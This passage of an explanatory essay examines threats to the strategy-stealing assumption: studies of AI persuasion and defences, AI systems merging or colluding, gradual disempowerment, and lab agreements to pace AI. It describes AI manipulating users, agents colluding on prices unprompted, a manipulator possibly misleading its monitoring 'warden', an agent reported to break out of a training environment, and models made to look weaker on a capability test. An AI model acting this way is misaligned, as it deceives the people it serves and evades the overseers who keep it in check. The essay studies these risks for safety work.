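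Carlsmith has more doubts about open competition. A party willing to burn up a whole galaxy might reach the next one slightly sooner than a party that wants to use the first. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, despite the risks of imposing that restraint. The commenter agreed that people would need serious precautions if defence turned out not to have the advantage, or while they were still unsure whether it did.

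An advantage for defence would also favour whoever reaches the stars first. Christiano considers a delay of a few decades unimportant because the stars will last for billions of years, but this holds only if nobody else takes them in the meantime. If a rival's probes leave Earth fifty years earlier and travel at the same speed, they reach every star fifty years earlier. If those stars were easy to defend, people who had waited to think carefully could lose almost all of them without a fight.

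The same commenter raised vacuum decay as an extreme case. Physicists have speculated that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a shift to a more stable one could begin at a single point and spread at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody knows whether technology could trigger this. If it could, a party with a tiny share of resources could destroy everything within reach, and no shelter or weapon would help once the decay had begun. People would have to prevent it everywhere they or their rivals had settled.

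## Changing minds and protecting them

A rival that can change what people want may not need to kill them or destroy what they own. Two of the items on Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail involve persuasion. A rival can change the mind of the person an AI serves, and some values are easier to persuade people to adopt than others.

### Turning a user and winning converts

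Suppose an aligned AI manages a fortune and will spend it on whatever its user wants. A rival might find it easier to persuade the user to give the fortune to a cause the rival controls than to make money faster than the AI. The AI would then hand over the money, and by the user's new standards it would have done nothing wrong. If the rival is an AI that wants paperclips, people can't respond in the same way, because it has no user to persuade.

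An AI that follows the preferences its user would have on reflection, without the effects of manipulation, might refuse to hand over the money. But it would have to judge which of the user's changes of mind were genuine, and it might overrule someone who had been persuaded by a good argument.

Asymmetric persuasion can happen even if nobody lies and every AI serves its user faithfully. A creed that fits in one sentence may win converts faster than values full of exceptions and doubts. People with complicated values could run the same campaign with equally good AI and still win fewer converts, because they would have to argue for their own values instead of the simple ones.

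Suppose each side campaigns in proportion to its resources, and converts bring their resources with them. If the arguments work equally well for both sides, conversions cancel out and the shares stay the same. But if easier arguments make the simple creed's resources grow by 10% a year relative to everyone else's, it goes from 1% of all resources to half in about 48 years. Finnveden noted that this failure matters only while people are an important part of the contest, since a convert who controls no resources adds nothing to a rival's share.

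### Why people may refuse isolation

A rival can't persuade someone who never receives its messages, even with methods of persuasion that nobody understands. An aligned AI can gather resources without its user's help, so the user could spend decades in an isolated community without losing any of their share of resources.

Christiano's 2021 essay on deliberation and competition gives several reasons why people would want to stay in contact. They have to talk to each other to settle their disagreements. Other people have knowledge they lack and help to keep them sane, and hearing a view from someone who takes it seriously is part of judging it. But one person can filter what they tell another or play on the other's fears, and both have a motive to become smarter quickly to manipulate each other, even if this means relying on an unaligned AI. Christiano didn't think aligning AI addresses this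 problem, and added, "I'm not sure there's any clean answer".

He did suggest some partial answers. Alice and Bob could think separately, perhaps for a very long time, and talk again when they are ready. By then either of them might secretly have become hostile, so they might need to share detailed histories of their time apart. They could also agree early on not to manipulate each other. Any such rule would hurt the people who do best without it, such as those with plenty of money for advertising, and they could use that advantage to resist it.

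Christiano says much of this part of the essay was inspired by Wei Dai, who had raised many of these issues over the years. One commenter worried that persuasion could become powerful enough to block deliberation. For example, Alice might be unable to tell whether Bob, or an AI acting for him, was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trusted one another could still think together, but mistrust would stop them from sharing what they learned with the rest of the world.

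Isolation does little to counter asymmetric persuasion, because those who withdraw keep their own values while advocates of the simple creed continue to recruit everyone else.

### How far AI can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points out of 100 towards the position the model argued for. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

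Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked 27% better than telling them "Be as persuasive as you can". Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 argued more persuasively about political topics when it had people's demographic details. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Any side with a capable model can produce many claims, but if tailoring mattered a great deal, whoever held the most personal data would have an advantage that others could not copy.

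AI persuasion also works in real election campaigns. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments covering presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a Canadian federal election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds with an AI changed people's voting intentions by much more than political advertising usually does. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia press release, 2025).

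People already find it hard to match AI at persuasion without an AI of their own. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

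This puts anyone who has to resist an AI alone at a disadvantage, but another AI can match its speed and volume at low cost. The 2025 experiments included a model with only 8 billion parameters, whose effect rose from about 6 to 9 points when a second model picked its most persuasive replies. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A group with few resources could therefore persuade individuals about as well as a rich one, though it would reach fewer of them.

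### Whether the truth has an advantage

True claims might be easier to argue for than false ones, which would favour people whose beliefs are accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a model without safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. These two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

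Two of the study's results do favour the truth. Arguments against a theory were more likely to cause very large changes in belief, moving 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. In a later experiment with four newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post and said whether they would share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but never rose by more than 9 points after a model argued for it. If people hesitate to repeat a claim they only half believe, false beliefs will spread more slowly than these private changes of mind suggest.

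The more persuasive models in the 2025 experiments tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that in the election experiments, the AI was less accurate when it supported right-wing positions. But the false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

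Refusing to lie therefore seems to make a party only slightly less persuasive when its conclusion is true, but much less persuasive when its conclusion is false. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by almost two thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed.

All this concerns factual claims, but asymmetric persuasion is about values, which people can't look up. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

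### Persuasion in ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built for the study. With some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

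In the hidden campaign, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw it mentioned. Among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully would probably change more minds, but it would be easier to catch.

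The experiment also shows how hard it is to predict which side will have the advantage. The chatbot found more natural openings to argue for basic income than against it, and its hidden arguments moved opponents more than supporters. In open conversation, supporters moved almost twice as far as opponents. These comparisons suggest that the same position can have an advantage under one method of persuasion and a disadvantage under another. They are exploratory and cover only one policy, so they don't show that simple ideologies win.

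Most of the effect of a conversation wears off. About 40% remained after a month in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and about a third did in the election experiments. In the experiment with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The fading of persuasion matters less if the persuader needs only one decision. Someone who signs over a fortune during a week of enthusiasm doesn't get it back when the enthusiasm passes. People could protect themselves by requiring a second confirmation, after a delay, for large transfers. If the results above applied to such decisions, a ten-month delay would remove about 85% of the effect of a single conversation, though a persistent rival could keep talking to them throughout.

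### Warnings, corrections and a second AI

Four kinds of defence have been through experiments, which differ too much for a direct ranking.

| Defence | Effect on misleading or hidden persuasion | Effect on honest persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A short warning before the conversation | Political persuasion falls by 48% | Unknown |
| A correction afterwards | Belief in a conspiracy theory falls by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it began | Corrections leave the effect of accurate arguments in place |
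| An instruction to use only accurate arguments | The rise in conspiracy belief shrinks from 11.9 points to 4.6 | The fall in conspiracy belief changes from 12.9 points to 11.0, which is not significant |
| A second AI that advises the user | The manipulator gets its way in 30.4% of cases instead of 65.4% | Honest advisers succeed 8.6 percentage points less often |

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a warning of a few sentences to tell participants that models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Adding which way the model would argue gave no detectable further protection. The two experiments, with 3,208 people in total, didn't test whether the warning also weakens accurate arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe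 and Robison, 2026) gives some reason to think it might. When ChatGPT tried to persuade people of views that academic economists share, it was less persuasive if they thought it was politically biased. A defence that weakens true and false arguments equally would reduce persuasion without favouring the true ones.

Corrections worked well partly because the researchers knew who had heard which false claims and could respond immediately. Instructing a model to be accurate works only if its developer wants it to comply, so a rival would leave the instruction out. Fact-checking also doesn't catch someone who misleads with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 5 to 11.5 points.

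Having a second AI warn the user about manipulation is the defense closest to what an aligned assistant could do. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with advice from an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. A "warden" model read the conversation and sent the user private warnings, but it could not block anything. It worked even though it was weaker than the manipulator. Its main fault was raising false alarms. In the hiring task, for example, it too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user.

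People can also learn from experience which advisers to trust, but only if they find out when the advice was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed science and logic questions with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. They followed the assistant 21% of the time if they saw the correct answer after each question, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Nobody can supply correct answers about what people should want from the far future, so bad advice about values could go unnoticed for a very long time.

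The same difficulty arises in training an AI to screen messages. In one online discussion, a participant hoped that AI could recognise philosophy designed to persuade, and another asked how anyone would train it to tell such philosophy from correct philosophy. Developers can label false claims about vaccines, but they have no agreed way to label moral arguments.

### Several advisers with different biases

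A user who can't find one trustworthy adviser might still do well with several untrustworthy ones. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proved this for a user, Alice, who consults k AI providers before choosing an action. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' interests comes close to her own:

u_A(a, y) ≈ w_1 U_1(a, y) + … + w_k U_k(a, y) + c

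Here u_A is how good action a is for Alice when the state of the world is y, each U is how good it is for one provider, the weights w are nonnegative, and c is a constant. The approximation has to hold for every action and state. If it does, Alice's interests lie near the convex hull of the providers' interests.

In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours its sponsor's drugs. Because each drug has only one maker, the biases cancel out when averaged, as long as all the relevant companies take part. Suppose any one provider could use its model to tell the doctor which treatment is best. If she is doing worse than she could, the weighted total of the providers' interests is also lower than it could be, so at least one provider would gain by telling her. Competition therefore leads to good advice even though every adviser is biased.

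Biases that all the providers share don't cancel out. Every drug company would prefer to sell a patient a drug, even if the best treatment is exercise. AI providers might likewise all want people to depend more on AI. The proof also assumes that providers fix in advance how their models will converse, and that Alice knows these rules or can test the models before choosing one.

Most importantly, the proof assumes that what Alice wants is fixed. It covers advisers who might hide facts from her, but not an adviser who changes her values. Competing providers could therefore help AI users avoid being misled about the world and still leave them open to persuasion that turns them against their own earlier aims.

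### Comparing the cost of persuasion with the cost of defence

To judge whether persuasion favours attackers in a particular world, someone could do the following:

1. Choose a belief or value that affects how people use their influence, and identify the people who matter most.
2. Estimate what it costs to change one person's mind for long enough to affect a decision. This includes the cost of getting their attention.
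3. Estimate what it costs to prevent the change, counting any honest advice that the defence makes people reject.
4. Estimate what it costs to reverse the change, including the cost of finding the people affected.
5. Repeat the estimates for true claims as well as false ones, and for complicated values as well as simple ones. A defence is most useful if it makes false claims more expensive to spread without doing the same to true ones.

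Finding the people a rival has misled could take more work than correcting them. In the conspiracy experiments, one corrective conversation more than reversed the effect of a misleading one. But if a rival misleads one person in 100 and nobody knows which one, defenders need 100 conversations for each of the rival's. A majority with 99 times the rival's resources could hold only 99. If defenders can narrow each search to ten people, they need only ten conversations.

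The net benefit of guarding against manipulation depends on how common it is. The warden in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues prevented 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations, but it also prevented 8.6 good ones in every 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, using the warden all the time does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as a lost good one, the threshold falls to 2.4%. A suspicious assistant may therefore be worth having for someone who controls a large fortune, even if manipulation is rare.

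These numbers come from today's models and are weak evidence about much stronger ones. In the 2025 experiments, ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion, but two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points because of their training. Extrapolating from computing power alone could therefore be badly wrong. The experiments also mostly test short written conversations with paid participants. A much more capable AI could spend years becoming someone's closest friend, or influence them through everyone they know, and no ethical experiment could test how far that would change their values.

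Results on defence are just as hard to extrapolate. In simulations, wardens much weaker than the manipulator reduced its success rate by 21 percentage points on average, which is encouraging for people who would have to rely on a weaker AI they trust. But a warden has to read the manipulator's messages, and a sufficiently capable manipulator might write ones that mislead the warden too.

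## Divided humans and AI systems that act together

People who resist manipulation keep their own values and their disagreements. These disagreements lead to the ninth failure on Christiano's list: if unaligned AIs can pool their resources and humans can't, a small bloc of AIs may gain much more than its share.

### Why explicit aims are easier to combine

Christiano thinks AIs are especially likely to have long-term aims that they can state and reason about formally. Suppose U₁ measures how well an outcome satisfies one AI and U₂ how well it satisfies another. The two could agree to pursue

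w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

Once they settle on the weight w, they have nothing left to disagree about and could hand everything they own to a new AI that pursues this sum. Two people who own a company together can't use this formula if they haven't decided what they ultimately want, so they need rules about who makes decisions, how to divide the profits and what happens if they fall out.

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but makes it easier for managers and staff to serve their own interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs.

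An aligned AI may be unable to join such a merger. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, points out that an AI without a human overseer has little reason to merge with one that a person can shut down or modify. This corrigibility could therefore keep people's AIs out of the most efficient alliances. Dai also doubted that AIs able to merge would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on such laws to protect them too.

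Current AIs can't merge in this way, and future ones would still have to agree on w. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically, and that aligning the systems would not reduce this risk enough.

Christiano suggests several ways for undecided people to share power. They could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of all of them. They could also postpone the lottery, and use the time to become wiser and agree on how the winner will treat everyone else. A less drastic method is to divide fairly whatever an alliance produces, perhaps with votes that can overrule certain uses. Christiano expects these methods to work much better among people who trust one another not to make threats with their share. He thinks the methods are good enough that the ninth failure probably won't be a big problem.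 Dai was less sure, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard.

### Companies whose workers all want the same thing

AIs don't need formal aims to avoid these frictions. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that copies of one AI could run far larger organisations than people can. Large companies already have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing eventually.

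Many of those costs come from differences in values. A buyer won't tell a monopolist how much a product is worth to them, because the monopolist would charge that much. The monopolist has to guess, and the price ends up too high for some people who would have paid more than the product cost to make. Copies of an AI with the same values could ask each other and get honest answers. They would also have no reason to shirk, hide mistakes or fight over promotion. A commenter noted that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made a similar point about secrecy, which is that an AI project has no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe.

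This argument also applies to aligned AI. If all the workers in a company are copies of an AI that serves its chief executive, the company avoids the same costs. But ninety people with ninety aligned AIs still have ninety sets of aims, even if the AIs are copies of the same model. The advantage therefore goes to whoever puts many AIs under one set of aims, and that could be an unaligned AI or a dictator. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AI, perhaps serving a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused.

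Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but expected merger laws to restrain companies, so he worried mainly about governments that their people no longer control. Dai replied that countries limit the size of companies partly because huge companies are inefficient. If AI removes the inefficiency, competition between countries will push against those limits, although voters who fear concentrated power may still defend them. Shah questioned whether countries compete on efficiency, since a less efficient country doesn't disappear. Dai answered that it would still fall behind in resources and bargaining power. That matters because the strategy-stealing assumption is about shares of influence.

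### The teams in Taylor's proof

Humanity doesn't have to unite for Taylor's proof to work, because the teams in it can ignore one another. But the members of each team must coordinate as well as the rival's members do. In the 99-to-1 case, each team needs about 1% of the world's resources, roughly the Netherlands' share of the world economy. If people can only form smaller groups, and larger groups get more out of each unit of resources, the proof no longer guarantees that people keep their share.

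A simple model shows how much they could lose. Suppose the influence a group gains is proportional to its size raised to the power a, and the total is then divided accordingly. If a is 1, doubling a group's size doubles its influence. If a is above 1, doubling its size more than doubles its influence. Let s be the AI bloc's starting share and g the share held by each human group. The ratio of AI to human influence becomes

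[s / (1 − s)] × (s / g)^(a − 1)

The table shows the final share of an AI bloc that starts with 10%.

| How humans organise the other 90% | a = 1 | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety groups of 1% | 10% | 15% | 26% |
| Eighteen groups of 5% | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| Nine groups of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One group of 90% | 10% | 7% | 4% |

Humans recover most of the loss by forming groups half as large as the bloc. If their groups are larger than the bloc, gains from size favour humans.

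The table describes a single contest. If each party takes its winnings into another contest of the same kind, the bloc's lead grows. With a at 1.2 and ninety separate human groups, the bloc's share rises from 10% to 15%, then 23%, 37% and 57%. Humans who never combine can therefore lose their majority after four rounds, even if the gain from size is modest.

### Estimating the gain from size

To estimate a, someone could compare groups that differ in size but are otherwise similar:

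a = ln(ratio of influence gained) / ln(ratio of sizes)

If a group with twice the resources gains 2.3 times the influence, a is about 1.2. If it gains 2.8 times the influence, a is about 1.5. The comparison should use influence and not just output, since a large company may produce more goods without gaining more say over how people use them.

Computing is one likely source of gains. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better one. If the better model produces 15% more with the same computing power, total output rises 2.3 times, so *a* is again about 1.2. For *a* to reach 1.5, the model would have to produce 41% more with the same computing power after every doubling. Epoch AI adds that falling prices may reduce the gain as AI produces more. Small groups can also share this advantage by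 renting the same model or paying jointly to train one, provided they trust it to serve each of them.

Shared values don't remove every limit on size. In Shah's experience of large companies, the overall plan was too big and complicated to understand, even for someone who wanted to help. Copies of an AI may also know different things, and sharing all of that knowledge takes effort. Dai thought a giant organisation could avoid much of this by running its divisions almost as separate companies. Shah replied that if each division became a monopoly, nobody could tell whether it was doing badly without a competitor to compare it with. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that differences in values are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, and recalled that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets.

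The value of *a* probably also changes with a group's size. A group may gain a lot by growing from a workshop to a factory and little by growing from one continent to two, so estimates of *a* from ordinary companies may not hold for a bloc with 10% of the world.

### How AI agents work together now

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI agents cooperated in some settings and failed to in others. In simulated markets, agents running competing businesses sometimes kept prices high without being told to collude. In repeated games, language models tended to do well when they could look after their own interests, but worse when two players needed to take turns getting what they wanted. Pairs of coding agents could do worse on a shared job than one agent doing all of it, partly because they sent vague messages or misjudged what their partner was doing.

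The coding agents were working towards the same result, so conflicting aims don't explain their failures. This supports Shah's point that communication limits an organisation even when its members want the same thing. But developers have strong commercial reasons to fix such failures, and the fixes would also help a bloc of AIs. The price experiments are more worrying, because they suggest that agents can cooperate at other people's expense without merging or even explicitly agreeing to cooperate. None of these experiments measures how much influence a bloc of AIs could gain in the real economy.

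### Stopping a minority

Christiano's main reply is that a large majority can forbid, tax or forcibly stop a minority's strategy instead of matching it. In the example with a at 1.2, humans could tax away a third of what the AI bloc gains and share the proceeds, which would return the bloc to 10%. With a at 1.5, they would need to take a little over 60%. They could also ban such mergers and break the bloc into ten parts, each the size of a human group.

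This takes some unity, but much less than running a joint organisation would. Ninety groups can agree to ban AI mergers even if they disagree about everything else. They still have to notice the bloc while they are strong enough to act, and somebody has to pay for enforcement. A group that pays for it alone gets only a ninetieth of the benefit, so each would prefer that another group paid.

The bloc can also try to win over members of the majority by offering them influence. If one human group acting alone has one unit of influence and a is 1.2, the bloc has 15.8 units and would have 17.8 if one more group joined. It can therefore offer that group almost two units and still gain. Two human groups that join forces get only 2.3 units, or 1.15 each. Unless people care about whom they are helping, or the law forbids it, the first groups to form an alliance have a reason to choose the AIs. Christiano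 said in a comment that he was particularly concerned about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Competition that agreement cannot end

Whether agreement can replace force depends on what the rival wants. Carlsmith distinguishes competition that leaves everyone worse off than an available alternative would from competition that favours one set of values. An arms race can be the first kind, since both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, and both gain from a treaty they can trust. Carlsmith is optimistic about ending many such contests, partly because better technology may make commitments easier to keep.

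Agreements do less to remove an advantage that one side already has. Suppose an AI bloc with 10% of all resources could raise its share to 15% by fighting, but the fight would destroy a fifth of the total. The bloc would end up with 12% of the original total and humans with 68%. Both would do better to agree to divide the undamaged total 15 to 85, though the humans' share would still fall from 90%. The bloc would reject an agreement that left it with 10%, because it could get 12% by fighting.

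Even this bargain may be impossible with an AI that has locust-like values. An AI that wants paperclips would rather not burn resources it could turn into paperclips, but one that values the burning itself loses nothing by it, and one that loves weapons has no reason to end an arms race. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such a rival to cooperating with a leopard. He concedes that he chose locust-like values to be an awkward example. Real competition may never produce exactly those values, although he thinks it could push many other values in the same direction.

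People would then have to prevent such values from arising, or prevent agents that hold them from gaining power. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating such agents, and limits on space settlement, population growth, technology and military power. He finds these measures frightening, and compares them to Cronus, who ate his children after hearing that one would overthrow him. A government strong enough to stop every dangerous AI could also stop every human opponent. If its police and officials were copies of one obedient AI, it would lack the internal friction that makes human tyrannies less efficient.

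Central control could also fail in less dramatic ways. The controllers might protect their own position, as guilds and monopolies do, or end the experiments by which people learn what is good. They would have to foresee new threats and keep their own values from drifting without freezing them completely. Carlsmith warns that people tend to picture the ideal version of central control and then get a worse one. He still favours some constraint. When a questioner said this sounded much like liberal democracy's targeted limits on capitalism, he largely agreed and said the answer may be a fairly boring mixture of freedom and control.

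Dividing the power to enforce limits among several governments or institutions would reduce the danger of tyranny, but they would have to coordinate again. The majority's power to forbid is therefore most useful where a narrow rule is enough and people can check that everyone is following it.

### Proposed limits on AI capability

AI companies are now trying to agree on a rule of this kind. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described them as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that month, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing development if this became necessary. According to The Decoder,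 the statement warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that tools to coordinate didn't yet exist.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own figures even though they help competitors. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities a model gave to the words that actually came next, its loss and perplexity are

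loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

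Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies measure loss after a model's first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in ability. A company close to the limit could also make its model look weaker than it is by neglecting the kind of text used in the test.

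Limiting computing power instead would miss gains from using it more efficiently, which seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, who wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than computing power alone.

If the companies all fear losing control of AI, an agreement can end their race, and two of them have already given up some secrecy to make one possible. A company that doubts the danger, or hopes to overtake the leaders while they wait, has less reason to join. According to Constantin, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a training environment, and said that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Until companies can check one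 another's compliance, any company that pauses risks losing ground to those that don't.

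## Whether institutions keep serving people who are no longer needed

Competition discourages AI companies from pausing, and it gives other companies and governments a reason to replace people with AI. Even if each AI does what its operator asks, people may not be able to keep the resources their AIs gather. A bank balance or a vote is worth something only while banks, courts and governments honour it. So far, these institutions have needed people's work, taxes and cooperation.

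### Institutions with aims of their own

The third failure on Christiano's list is that companies, agencies and other institutions can also end up pursuing aims that nobody would choose. An organisation may be easier to run well if its aim is easy to measure, such as market value, than if its aim is a good life for its members. If so, organisations that pursue market value will gain influence, even if few people care much about market value.

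For Christiano, the lasting danger is an institution that plans well for the wrong goal. Short-sightedness alone doesn't worry him, because a company that considers only this quarter's profits tends to lose eventually to one that plans ahead. In 2019 he thought institutions with the wrong goals were a less serious problem than AI alignment, because institutions were considerably weaker than people in the relevant sense. Part of that weakness may come from employees who can object, leak documents or resign, so this reassurance may not hold once institutions no longer need those employees.

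### Why being needed has protected people

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many ordinary replacements of people by AI, without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins its argument with how people influence institutions now. They do it deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because little works unless they cooperate. Someone in a rich country can easily buy coffee because they have money, and they have money because somebody needs their work. People tend to overlook the protection they get from being needed because they have never lived without it.

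In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for people's work. If AI does the work, that 60% no longer goes to workers. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company whose managers check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Students have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire. People might grow richer at first while making a smaller share of economic decisions. Later, AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials, and some might struggle to afford necessities even in a booming economy.

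Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea can spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Articles about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting now produce the same personality in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

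Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." For example, a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey, but an automated army removes that doubt.

Using one institution to correct another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on a government they once funded, and so shift power from them to the government. Duvenaud expects many people in that position to become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay them more would be their only way to become better off. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with their own profits for decades. *Memetic Capture*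 (2026) puts culture at the start of this process, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough to preserve human influence. A company's AI might raise profits, a ministry's AI might raise revenue and a website's AI might hold people's attention. Each would be doing what its operator asked, but none would have been asked to keep people in control of society as a whole.

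This argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people still did essential work, people would keep much of their leverage.

### Owners who can ask an honest AI

The AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but doubts that they will all lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if AIs own nothing, everything they earn goes to the people who own them. If AIs keep their wages, companies can make more AIs until competition drives those wages down to the cost of running an AI. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. Owners would not have to slow their AIs down by checking every decision.

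Davidson expects people with money to keep their cultural influence too, because they decide what sells. He thinks people who consume harmful AI content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. As for the state, he doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could lose control if they had solved alignment. They could ask a truthful AI whether they were heading for disaster. There are only dozens of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed, then take charge of whatever the AIs had won. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A gradual loss of power would also leave time to study the problem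 and respond.

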